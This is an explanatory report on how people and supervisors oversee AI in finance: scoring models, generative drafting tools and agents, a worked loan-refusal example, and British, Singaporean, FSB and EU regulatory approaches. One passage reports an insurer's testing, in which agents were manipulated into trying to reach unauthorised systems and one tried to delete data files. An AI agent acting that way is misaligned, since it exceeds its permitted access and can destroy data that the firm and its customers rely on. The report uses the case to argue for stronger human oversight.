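# Human oversight and supervision of AI in finance

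## What AI does in finance and who supervises it

Human oversight of AI in finance means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct, limit or stop the AI systems that financial firms use. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, insurers to process claims, trading firms to forecast prices and payment companies to spot fraud. Oversight is shared between reviewers, the firm's employees who check, approve or override a system's output, and supervisors, the public authorities that examine financial firms and enforce the rules.

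Finance adopted AI early because so much of its work is forecasting. In *It's still not magic*, a 2026 report for the London Foundation for Banking & Finance, Patel describes AI applications as prediction machines and finance as an industry that depends on predictions about repayment, insurable risks and suspicious transactions. More recently, firms have added systems that write text or take actions, and the people overseeing them face different problems from those checking a forecast.

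### Three kinds of system

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a number or a category. In loan scoring, the standard example, the model uses income, debts and past payments to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Developers give a learning program the records of past loans, including which ones were not repaid, and the program fits a formula to them, so nobody writes the scoring rule by hand. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, classes such models as traditional AI in its draft guidance *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in June 2026.

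One regional bank in the draft's case studies uses predictive models to spot early signs of cash trouble among its small-business borrowers. In 2022 the models flagged more than 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers ran into difficulty, and more than 80% of the borrowers identified as at risk avoided default. These figures are less conclusive than they look, because the case study doesn't report how many healthy businesses were flagged or give a comparison with borrowers the bank left alone. A model that flagged every borrower would catch all the bad loans, and most of the borrowers it flagged would not have defaulted anyway.

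A generative model produces new content, such as text, in response to a request. For example, it can draft a reply to a customer who asks why a card payment failed. Checking a draft is harder than checking a forecast because many replies can be acceptable and a false one can read as smoothly as a true one. The FSB describes an insurer that gave its claims staff a large language model (a generative model that works with text), even though the vendor admitted that it did not fully understand how the model produced its outputs. The insurer does not send these outputs directly to customers, and a qualified person checks them before anyone uses them.

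In lending, a mid-sized bank described in the same guidance uses a generative model to draft credit proposals for small businesses. This cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy. If that is a rate per figure, a proposal with ten figures would contain nearly two wrong ones on average, and the bank would depend heavily on the person who reads the draft to catch them.

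An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases or payment systems. An agent that handles supplier invoices might read an invoice, match it to an order, look up the supplier's account and prepare a payment. It then either leaves the payment for an employee to release or sends the money itself. According to the FSB, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will still make at least one mistake in about a quarter of 300-step runs.

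Agents also make mistakes that no one would expect from a tool that forecasts or drafts letters. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The June draft had suggested that firms adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped that advice from the final text and warned instead that "AI agents do not reason like humans". The change is sensible, because a manager can assume that a clerk told to clear a backlog of invoices knows not to pay the doubtful ones, but cannot safely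 assume this of an agent.

### One loan application

A single loan involves most of the choices in designing oversight. In a hypothetical case, a self-employed electrician asks her bank for $10,000 to replace a van.

The bank first collects the electrician's credit file and, with her permission, the record of payments into her account. Lenders call payment and cash-flow records alternative data, and the FSB notes that they can help lenders judge people whom traditional methods assess badly, which may include people with uneven incomes. But her largest client pays into a second account, and the bank's data feed misses those payments. She could correct the record at this point if the bank showed it to her, and a bank employee could query the gap. Other employees had a chance to act long before she applied, when they chose the model's inputs. The FSB describes a retail lender whose compliance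 experts reviewed a model with hundreds of inputs and removed some that were correlated with characteristics the lender is not allowed to use.

The model then estimates her chance of default at 14%. It would have estimated 8% if the data had included the second account.

A score is an estimate, and it becomes a decision only when someone at the bank has chosen a cut-off. Suppose the bank earns $900 on such a loan if the borrower repays and loses $6,600 on average if she defaults. With a default probability of *p*, the expected profit is 900(1 − *p*) − 6,600*p*, or 900 − 7,500*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is 12%. The bank therefore refuses anyone who scores above 12%. At 14%, the electrician's loan would lose the bank $150 on average. At her true 8%, it would earn $300, so the missing account has led the bank to refuse a loan worth making. The manager who sets the cut-off can, for instance,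 send scores near it to a reviewer, who can override the refusal. If the bank had approved the loan, an agent might have paid out the money, with or without an employee to release it.

A generative model then drafts the notice sent to the electrician, which gives irregular income as the reason. An employee who compares the notice with the score will find that they agree, because both are based on the same incomplete record. Only the electrician knows that her income is regular, and the notice is her first chance to see what went wrong. If it stated only that she did not meet the bank's criteria, she would not know what to correct.

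Finally, she complains. A complaints handler could ask for statements from the second account, recalculate her score and reverse the refusal. A handler who reruns the model on the old data will get 14% again and reject the complaint. In many countries she could then take the complaint to an ombudsman or a court. Someone at the bank could also check how many other applicants with two accounts had the same problem, and fix the data feed for all of them.

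### Supervisors and the three lines of defence

Two kinds of public supervision apply to that loan. Prudential supervisors check that the firm is sound, meaning that it has enough capital to absorb its losses and can repay its depositors or meet its policyholders' claims. Conduct supervisors check that it treats its customers fairly and behaves properly in markets. Some countries give the two jobs to separate authorities and others combine them. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, handles prudential supervision of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handles conduct supervision. *Supervision of artificial intelligence in finance* (2026), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies, gives the aims of policy as stable and honest markets and the protection of financial consumers. Those aims cover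 both kinds of supervision.

Prudential and conduct supervisors can worry about different errors in the same scoring model. Suppose the bank holds 50,000 loans like the electrician's, and the model puts the average default rate at 6% when the true rate is 10%. The bank will suffer 2,000 unexpected defaults, each leaving it $7,500 worse off than a repaid loan would have, for a total of $15 million. A prudential supervisor cares a great deal about that. Now suppose the model is right on average, but the faulty data feed leads the bank to refuse 500 sound applicants. The bank forgoes $300 on each, or $150,000 in all. Nothing in its accounts would draw attention to this, yet 500 people have gone without loans they should have had. Finding them is the job of conduct supervisors. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, draws partly on what the authority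 has found while supervising firms.

Supervisors cannot watch every model, so they rely on the firm's internal checks, which the industry organises into three lines of defence. The first line is the business that uses the system. At the electrician's bank, this is the lending department, which is responsible for the scoring model's results and runs the everyday controls on it. The second line is the risk function, which monitors AI risks across the bank and independently tests the lending department's work. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two have done what they should.

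According to the FSB, the people who test and audit a system must stay separate from the team that built it, and must have the skill and standing to challenge that team. Skill is harder to secure than standing. A risk function that can confirm the accuracy of the bank's model on past loans, but has no one who knows where the payment data comes from, would approve the electrician's model without objection. The same bank also pays all three lines, which is one reason to have supervisors outside it.

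### What sets finance apart

Finance has had supervisory authorities for decades, while in many other fields that use AI, lawmakers are still deciding who should oversee it and with what powers. Financial supervisors can generally enter a firm, demand its records, fine it and bar its managers from the industry, though the details differ between countries. They can use those powers on a firm that lends unfairly or keeps poor controls without waiting for a law about AI. According to *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, financial regulation in OECD countries is broadly neutral about technology, so existing requirements apply to a loan refusal whether it comes from a clerk or a model. The FSB has none of these powers. Its twelve practices are voluntary, as DIGIT notes, and have force only where national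 authorities choose to act on them.

The speed and scale of the systems make those powers harder to exercise. The FSB describes a large international bank whose fraud monitoring covers more than 80 million signals a day. An employee who checked one signal every ten seconds would see 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the bank would need almost 28,000 people to check them all. Instead, an agent studies the patterns and proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The analysts therefore review a manageable number of rules, which software applies to the payments. The bank reports that its fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, although other changes could account for part of that.

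Financial firms also affect each other through the markets and suppliers they share. If ten lenders buy their scoring from the same company, and that company's data feed misses second accounts, an applicant who has one can be refused by all ten, while each lender sees only its own refusal. Trading systems built on similar models may all sell the same asset at nearly the same time, each sale lowering the price for the others. Patel observes that what is prudent for each firm can endanger the system, and a reviewer inside a single firm cannot see this happening.

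### The design question

Anyone designing oversight for such systems has to decide who must know what, who may intervene, and who is accountable afterwards. These can be different people. In the electrician's case, the bank needed to know about the second account, and only she could have told it. The reviewer and the complaints handler had the power to change the outcome. The head of lending might be accountable for the refusal without ever having seen the application, even though the fault lay in a data feed that another department or an outside supplier maintains.

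A common reply is to put a human in the loop, meaning that a person approves every decision before it takes effect. *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* reports that many firms struggle to explain how this should work in practice. Suppose the electrician's bank does it and gives a reviewer 120 refusals a day, which leaves four minutes for each. The reviewer's screen shows the score and the main reasons for it, but not that an account is missing. Overturning a refusal takes a written case and a manager's signature, and the bank measures reviewers by how many files they close. The reviewer confirms the refusal, as most people would, and the error remains even though a person approved the decision.

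Patel argues that human intervention works only when people have the time, expertise, authority and confidence to challenge the system. In its draft, the FSB asks for "ability, authority, and incentive", and lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the misconceptions that weaken it. These arguments about what review requires do not measure how often reviewers catch errors, but they do explain why the bank's arrangement fails in several ways. More time would not have helped a reviewer who could not see the missing account. Even if the account had been visible, a reviewer whose pay depends on closing files would have had little incentive to pursue it.

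Agents add to this difficulty because they can reach a goal by many routes, and a firm cannot test all the relevant ones before deployment, according to the same OECD.AI article. Firms often rely on human control to cover what they could not test, but an employee who releases a payment sees the last step and perhaps none of the hundreds before it. The Express Tribune reports that the FSB, in its final guidance, asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Firms must still decide what the person approving will see and who is responsible for payments that set off no trigger.

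## Whether to rely on existing rules, guidance or AI-specific law

If a supervisor finds a reviewer at the electrician's bank confirming 120 refusals a day without the means to question any of them, the supervisor's options depend on the legal basis for oversight. Britain relies on general rules that apply to any technology. Singapore has proposed detailed guidelines on managing AI risk, and the FSB offers practices that firms everywhere can choose from. The European Union has passed an AI law that lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and sets duties for firms that build or use high-risk systems.

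These approaches overlap, since a bank in the EU still has to obey banking law and the British authorities publish guidance on their general rules. The choice is whether to leave a requirement such as "reviewers must have the authority to override" to the supervisor's judgement, write it into guidance that supervisors expect firms to follow, or make it law.

### Existing rules in Britain

The FCA has long held that it will not introduce rules specific to AI. Firms like this stance, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA relies instead on its general rules. The most important of these for customers is the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. The senior managers regime makes named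 executives answerable for parts of the firm.

The FCA can use its usual powers to inspect and fine a bank that breaks these rules, and it can also make the bank pay for an independent expert's report, restrict its business and order compensation. But no rule limits how many files a reviewer may handle in a day. To act against the electrician's bank, the FCA would have to argue that the empty review breached a general duty, for instance because the bank never noticed that it was turning away sound applicants.

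An examiner would spot the reviewer's workload within a day but might still struggle to show that it had harmed anyone. If the missing accounts explain 500 of the bank's 10,000 refusals, a random sample of 60 refusals should include about three of them. All three would look correct because the files contain no record of a second account.

Relying on existing rules gives Britain flexibility. The Consumer Duty covers scoring models, chatbots and agents that move customers' savings, and the FCA can apply it without first deciding whether a system counts as AI. But firms may learn what a general rule requires only after they have broken it. LawFuel reports that firms have found it hard to work out how the existing framework applies to AI in untested situations.

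In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises Britain's financial authorities, criticised this approach. It said the wait-and-see attitude of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee recommended comprehensive, practical guidance rather than an AI statute. It asked the FCA to publish this by the end of 2026 and to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who inside a firm should answer for the harm AI causes.

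The FCA's own review reached a more favourable conclusion in July. Sheldon Mills, who chaired it, had started work in late 2025, before the MPs' committee reported, although Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents the review as following the MPs' criticism. The FCA's board had asked how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the "overall regulatory framework remains sound". Respondents wanted clarity about the existing rules rather than changes to them, and no firm argued for changing the senior managers regime.

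This deserves a little less weight because Mills helped build the Consumer Duty, as the review's foreword acknowledges, and so was partly judging his own work. Firms also have an interest in keeping rules they already know how to follow. Their silence is decent evidence that the rules are workable for firms, but much weaker evidence that the rules protect customers.

However, Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit the current framework. One of the review's seven recommendations is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it. Another is to secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities a financial regulator oversees and those it does not. The review found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that the formal routes to redress will not apply.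 If the electrician had asked one of these tools whether to borrow and been given bad advice, the Consumer Duty might not have helped her, because the tool could fall outside the perimeter.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published a form of the guidance the MPs wanted, a page of good and poor practice. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running when something breaks). The FCA drew on its supervisory work, contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support. It also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*). This matters for oversight because a bank that cannot examine its supplier's model has little information to give its own reviewers.

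A collection of examples falls some way short of the comprehensive guidance the committee asked for. It helps most when a firm's arrangement closely resembles one of the examples. The electrician's bank has a reviewer, a written override procedure and a manager who signs off, so parts of its arrangement could match both a description of good practice and a description of bad practice. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, argues that insurers must distinguish between their uses of AI and fit controls to each. This is sound advice, but it leaves firms with the hard part, which is working out what controls each use needs.

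The examples may matter more as a signal of what the FCA will look for. LawFuel advises firms to map their AI uses against the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings from lawyers, who earn fees from such warnings, that the FCA is preparing supervisory and enforcement action over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. If they are right, the FCA will show that it can punish poor AI oversight without AI-specific rules, and firms will learn more from its decisions than from the examples.

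Five weeks after the October page, the FCA added a second one, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Many companies in the last two groups need no FCA licence. The FCA has much less leverage over these companies because it has no licence to restrict or withdraw if they fall short.

### Detailed guidance in Singapore and from the FSB

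Singapore sets out in detail what a well-run firm should do, but does not make most of it law. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, began consulting on its proposed Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in November 2025, with comments due by the end of January 2026. It proposed a 12-month transition period after issuing the final text.

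The consultation version of the MAS guidelines applies to all financial institutions and covers generative models and agents as well as predictive models. A firm should find out where it uses AI, keep an inventory of those uses and rate the materiality of each one, meaning how much harm it could do if it went wrong. MAS proposed basing this rating on the AI's impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The firm should then set its controls on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring according to the rating.

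MAS distinguishes guidelines from binding rules. Breaching a guideline is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. However, how well a firm follows guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. A bank without a proper AI inventory might therefore face closer inspection, but it would not be fined for that failing alone. MAS has separate legal powers to issue binding directions if persuasion fails. US bank supervisors have used guidance on model risk in a similar way.

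This gives the examiner and the bank something more specific to discuss than the Consumer Duty does. An examiner can ask for the inventory, look up the scoring model and ask why the bank rated its materiality as it did. If the bank rated the model "low" but let it decide thousands of applications, it would have to justify that rating, even if the examiner had not found a customer who was wronged.

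The FSB's guidance is even less binding. The FSB called its June draft a "menu" and did not intend it to set an international standard or prescribe one approach. Firms that use the menu must still meet their domestic legal duties. The final version is still a menu, with four practices for the organisation as a whole and eight for managing AI throughout its life cycle. DIGIT reports that larger institutions and critical functions may need more extensive safeguards, while smaller firms and low-risk uses can do with less.

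Most of the changes between June and October concerned agents. The FSB added triggers for human approval, dropped the "synthetic employees" advice and called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. It also warned that agents may interpret their goals "in unexpected ways", as The Express Tribune reports. Other revisions dealt with documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

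These changes are a good argument for guidance in general, because regulators can correct it quickly. The FSB published a piece of bad advice in June and removed it about four months later, after hearing from critics. Legislators move far more slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI law in April 2021, and on the current timetable the law's duties for credit scoring will begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years later.

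None of the FSB's twelve practices is devoted to consumer protection, so they address a bank's wrongful refusal of an applicant only indirectly, under headings such as data governance and human oversight. The FSB also did not design the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, although Orrick (2026) notes that some of them would help. Firms can ignore any of the practices, including the one on human oversight, and nobody can penalise them for departing from the FSB's text.

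Firms have the opposite worry, that supervisors will treat optional practices as requirements. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) judged the June practices "likely to influence supervisory practice" and advised firms to benchmark themselves against the framework. For example, the guidance might describe a large bank where one committee approves every AI tool. Examiners might then ask other banks why they have no such committee, and a lender with 40 staff could set one up just to stop the questions. An example meant to illustrate a principle would have become a requirement, without the consultation or legal challenge that a formal rule would allow.

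Supervisors should ask whether a firm has achieved the purpose of a practice described in guidance, and accept a different method if it works. This takes skilled examiners, because less experienced ones will find it safer to compare the firm with the example in the guidance.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, puts some oversight duties directly into law, and the heaviest apply to a list of high-risk uses. In finance, these include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except when the system is used to detect fraud. They also include assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

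The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out car insurance pricing, credit scoring of companies, trading systems and agents that send payments. Such an agent can cause larger losses than a faulty credit score, in far less time. The Commission can extend the list, but only through a formal procedure and within criteria set by the Act.

For uses on the list, Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and specifies others for the customer to put in place.

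Article 26 covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system. A bank that buys a scoring model must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank that builds its own model has the duties of both provider and deployer.

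The EU's AI Act avoids some duplication of the governance rules banks already follow. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law is treated as meeting the Act's monitoring duty, and it can keep the logs with its existing records. In most cases, the national financial supervisor also enforces the Act for banks and insurers. A bank must still appoint competent overseers and give its reviewers the power to overturn a refusal, even if it already has three lines of defence.

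A supervisor enforcing the Act can demand documents, order a firm to correct a system and have it withdrawn. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms the limit is the lower of the two. For a lender with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

The Act's high-risk duties would be more useful if they were already in force. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Models already in service by then will be covered only once their design changes significantly, so a bank that launches a scoring model earlier in 2027 and doesn't significantly change it could avoid the duties for years.

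The case for a statute is that it creates duties that a supervisor can enforce before anyone suffers a loss and that firms cannot treat as optional. The usual complaint is that law is rigid, and the narrow list and the long delay support it. A more serious weakness is that firms can meet requirements for "competence" and "support" on paper. A bank can send its reviewers on a half-day course, file the certificates and still give them only four minutes to review each refusal. A supervisor would then have to argue about what adequate support means, much as the FCA would under the Consumer Duty.

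### The same loan under each regime

The table shows how the differences would affect the electrician's bank if it operated in each place. The EU row describes the case where the bank built its own model and the Act's duties already apply to it.

| Legal basis | What the bank must or should do | What the supervisor can do about an empty review | What the electrician can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules (Britain) | Must act to deliver good outcomes and monitor them; no FCA rule requires a reviewer for each refusal | Fine the bank or order changes, after linking the review to a general duty | Complain to the bank, then to the ombudsman |
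| Guidance (Singapore, as proposed) | Should list the model, rate its materiality and match human oversight to the rating | Count the failing against the bank in its risk assessment; use other powers to give binding directions | Complain through ordinary channels; the guidelines give her no claim |
| AI-specific law (EU) | Must design the model for oversight and appoint reviewers with competence, authority and support | Cite the breach directly, order correction and fine | Complain to the authority; ask for an explanation |

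In Britain, consumer credit rules that are not specific to AI cover the electrician's van loan. They treat a sole trader who borrows up to £25,000 for business much like any other consumer. If she ran the same business through a limited company, the loan would generally not be covered. The EU's list draws a similar line, because it covers the creditworthiness of natural persons. Two electricians with identical vans and incomes can therefore get quite different protection if only one of them has incorporated.

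The EU supervisor could most easily challenge the reviewer's working conditions. It can compare the manager's signature and the targets for closing files with the words "authority" and "support" in the law, and doesn't need to prove that the bank refused anyone wrongly. An examiner in Singapore could raise the same facts, and the bank would probably change the conditions to avoid a poor assessment. The FCA could achieve the same result, but less directly.

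Even a well-supported reviewer may never see the missing account. The EU duty on input data addresses this problem most directly. If the feed regularly misses the second accounts of self-employed people, a supervisor could argue that the data do not represent them properly, though a bank's lawyers would reply that the data are representative of applicants overall. Britain's duty to monitor outcomes may work better. A bank that followed up its successful complaints would notice that many came from people with two accounts, and would then have to act on that finding.

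The electrician wants a loan, or at least some redress, and a fine paid by her bank gives her neither. The AI Act has no compensation scheme, so she would have to rely on other law. In Britain, the ombudsman can order the bank to put things right, and the decision binds the bank if she accepts it. This system, which Parliament set up long before AI became a concern, gives an individual a stronger remedy than anything in the AI Act.

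Detailed guidance therefore looks like a better first step than a broad AI statute for a country whose supervisors already have strong general powers and whose customers have a working ombudsman. Guidance can set out what a proper review involves, and the authority can correct it within months. Legislation is worth the wait where supervisors cannot readily penalise breaches of general principles, and it could be short. A duty to give reviewers the information, time and authority to change a decision would cover the electrician's bank, whether the score came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

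## Ranking AI uses by risk and deciding where a person must act

Guidance or law can require a bank to give its reviewers time and authority, but the bank still has to decide which of its AI systems need a reviewer. People cannot check every output, and many outputs, such as a suggested title for an internal memo, do not need checking. Firms usually list all their AI uses, rank them by the harm they could do, and then choose a human role for each one.

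### Listing every use

A firm's inventory usually starts with the AI systems it knowingly built or bought. At the electrician's bank, these would include the scoring model and the tool that drafts refusal notices. Other uses are easier to miss. Suppliers add AI to software the bank bought for another purpose, so a document system may gain an assistant in a routine update. Employees also use AI tools without permission, a practice known as shadow AI. A loan officer might paste an applicant's bank statements into a public chatbot for a summary, and the bank would have no record that AI was involved in the decision.

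In its June draft, the FSB advises firms to watch for both. The bank could compare its inventory with its purchasing records and network traffic, and ask staff which tools they use. Staff will answer more honestly if the bank promises not to punish them for tools they declare.

According to the draft, some large international banks keep a central inventory in dedicated software, while some banks with fewer AI uses keep theirs in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is good enough for a lender with a dozen systems, provided the entries would help someone outside the development team find a problem. The table shows the draft's fields, filled in for the electrician's bank.

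| Field | Possible entry for the scoring model | How an overseer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and prohibited uses | Loans to individuals and sole traders; not companies | Spot a use that nobody tested |
| Origin and version | Bought in; supplier must announce changes | Ask whether old test results still apply |
| Data sources | Credit file; payments into one linked account | Ask which applicants have income elsewhere |
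| Customers and products affected | 40,000 loan applicants a year | Judge how far an error would spread |
| Materiality and risk | High before controls, medium after | Ask for evidence that the controls work |
| Dependencies | Payment-data feed; notice-drafting tool | Trace a fault into other systems |
| Responsible people | Head of lending; a named owner for the data | Know who must fix a fault |
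| Limitations and test results | Less accurate for uneven incomes | See which weaknesses remain open |

The entry for data sources could have helped the electrician before she applied. Anyone who read "one linked account" and knew that self-employed people often have more than one might have asked how the model handles a second account. A vaguer entry, such as "customer data", would not have prompted that question.

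Records of AI agents need extra fields. The FSB describes banks that record an identifier for each agent, the tools it can use and the guardrails around it. Some banks reuse the same agent in several departments and certify it for work within defined boundaries. This saves effort, but each department has to apply those boundaries, since an agent certified to read invoices is not necessarily certified to pay them.

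Even a complete list of agents can miss the risks that arise between them. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Ramasamy argues that the unit of risk is the hand-off between agents, where context gets lost, while most firms inventory and validate each model separately. Suppose one agent reads an invoice and a second prepares the payment. The first extracts the correct amount but does not pass on a handwritten note that the customer disputes the bill. Both agents would pass their own tests, and the bank would still pay the disputed invoice. Ten agents could have 90 one-way hand-offs between them, so a bank should record the ones that occur and what each agent must pass on.

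### What surveys show about adoption and autonomy

Surveys give a rough idea of how much firms would have to put in their inventories. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 fintechs (technology-based financial firms), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% described their adoption as advanced.

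Those percentages describe 352 firms, 58% of them fintechs. The fintechs raise the average, since 47% of them reported advanced adoption, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. The 30% figure is the better guide to an established bank or insurer.

The Centre found that 52% of financial firms were adopting agents, but this includes the 29% that were still running pilots. Only 23% had gone further. A pilot may be one team trying an agent on invented data. Mills adds that most deployments of agents remain limited in scope and subject to human oversight.

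How much an AI system decides alone matters more for oversight than whether a firm uses AI. In a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, British firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. They rated 62% of uses as low in materiality and 16% as high. The survey also found that 75% of firms used AI, but the difference from the Cambridge figure does not show a trend because the two samples differ. The autonomy figures are probably out of date, since Mills notes that agents were effectively absent from surveys two years ago.

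All of these numbers are self-reported. Respondents can count only the uses they know about, so the numbers omit shadow AI and features buried in other software. Firms keen on AI may also be more willing to answer, which would inflate the numbers. Labels inflate them too because, as Mills points out, companies increasingly call older rules-based workflows "agentic". The Cambridge Centre found that 53% of financial firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI yet report high maturity in generative and agentic systems. This is possible because packaged tools are cheap, but it suggests that "maturity" can mean that many employees have a subscription.

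A survey of firms also provides little evidence about decisions, because it counts a lender with 40 staff as much as a bank with ten million customers. A firm could also accurately describe its system as "subject to human oversight" when the reviewer has four minutes per refusal. Supervisors could learn more by asking a sample of firms how many decisions each system made last month, how many a person saw first and how many that person changed. Firms have a reason to welcome better evidence, since 55% of those in the Cambridge survey named loss of human oversight as a top risk. The share was 60% among traditional institutions and 42% among regulators.

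### Ranking the uses

Once the bank has its inventory, it can rank each use by its materiality. The FSB divides this idea into "materiality", meaning a system's importance to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties, including those towards customers, and "risk", meaning the features that could cause harm. An agent that files documents does unimportant work, but if it can open the customer database, it could expose or delete thousands of records. Ranking the agent by its job description would put it near the bottom, so the ranking should reflect everything its access allows it to do.

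The FSB also asks firms to assess the risk of each use before and after controls. Keeping both ratings on file exposes a common circular mistake. For example, the bank might rate its scoring model "medium" because a reviewer checks refusals, then cut the reviewer's time because the model is only "medium", even though the rating depended on those checks.

Three further attributes help decide what kind of oversight a use needs. Reversibility determines whether a person must act beforehand or can correct mistakes later. A bank can lift a wrongful block on a card, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Speed determines whether a person could act in time. Explainability is the degree to which people can be told accurately and usefully why a system produced an output, and it affects whether a reviewer would have anything to judge. Firms often assign a person to compensate for an opaque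 model, but a reviewer who sees only a score of 14% can only agree with it or guess. That reviewer needs independent information, such as the applicant's statements.

Adding up scores for these attributes hides the information a bank needs to choose a human role. Suppose a bank scores each use from 1 to 3 on materiality, irreversibility, speed and opacity. An agent that instantly pays small invoices might score 1, 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 8. A tool that adjusts overdraft limits overnight might score 2 on everything, which also makes 8. But the invoice agent needs firm limits before it acts, because nobody can reliably recall the money, while an employee can correct the overdraft limits the next morning.

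Mills expects retail finance to settle on tiers of this kind, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or material to a customer. The tiers will need revising. The FSB notes that firms often try AI in a minor operation and then extend it to a critical one. A rating made at the pilot stage can therefore become badly wrong even if the software hasn't changed. The FSB recommends reassessing at regular intervals and after events such as an incident or a decision to expand. A board can also rule out some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas, which is the draft's example.

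### Six forms of oversight and five human roles

The FSB's June draft listed six common forms of human oversight under Sound Practice 10. Human oversight remained the tenth practice in the final October guidance, according to DIGIT.

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves every decision. The FSB suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.
- **AI-in-the-loop:** AI helps people to oversee other systems, for instance by raising alerts that employees investigate.
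- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts alone, and a person steps in periodically or when alerted. The FSB's example is a chatbot that calls in an employee when it detects that a customer is frustrated.
- **Human-in-command:** people set the system's limits and degree of autonomy without approving individual decisions. The FSB aims this at highly autonomous systems such as agents.
- **Kill switch:** a control halts the system or restricts it at once. It may shut down a trading algorithm completely or hand work back to people in stages.
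- **Contestability:** customers can appeal against an output, such as a loan refusal.

A bank can combine these forms. The electrician's bank could have a reviewer approve every refusal, let her appeal, and keep a switch that stops the model if the data feed breaks. Contestability is the only one of the six that involves the customer, and in this case only she knew about the missing account.

The Mills review describes five roles that a person can play as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool on demand, for example to summarise a product's terms. A collaborator plans and acts with the AI. A consultant contributes guidance or a decision while the AI does most of the preparation. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors a system that acts continuously within agreed limits. Mills does not predict that every use will move through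 all five roles, and expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous.

The two lists overlap only in part.

| Role on the spectrum | Nearest form of oversight | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | None needed as a separate step | The person does the task and uses AI to help |
| Collaborator | None | Person and AI share the work, so neither simply checks the other |
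| Consultant | In the loop or on the loop | Depends on whether the person decides or only advises |
| Approver | In the loop | The person may approve only key steps |
| Observer | On the loop or in command | The role covers both watching a system and setting its limits |

The consultant role is the hardest to place because the review describes it in two ways. In the review's summary, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the human decides. In its diagram of the spectrum, the AI leads and the human gives guidance, as when an agent builds a plan for switching accounts and asks the customer for preferences. "Human as consultant" in a bank's policy could therefore mean either that a person makes each decision or that the software does, so the policy should state who decides instead of using the label.

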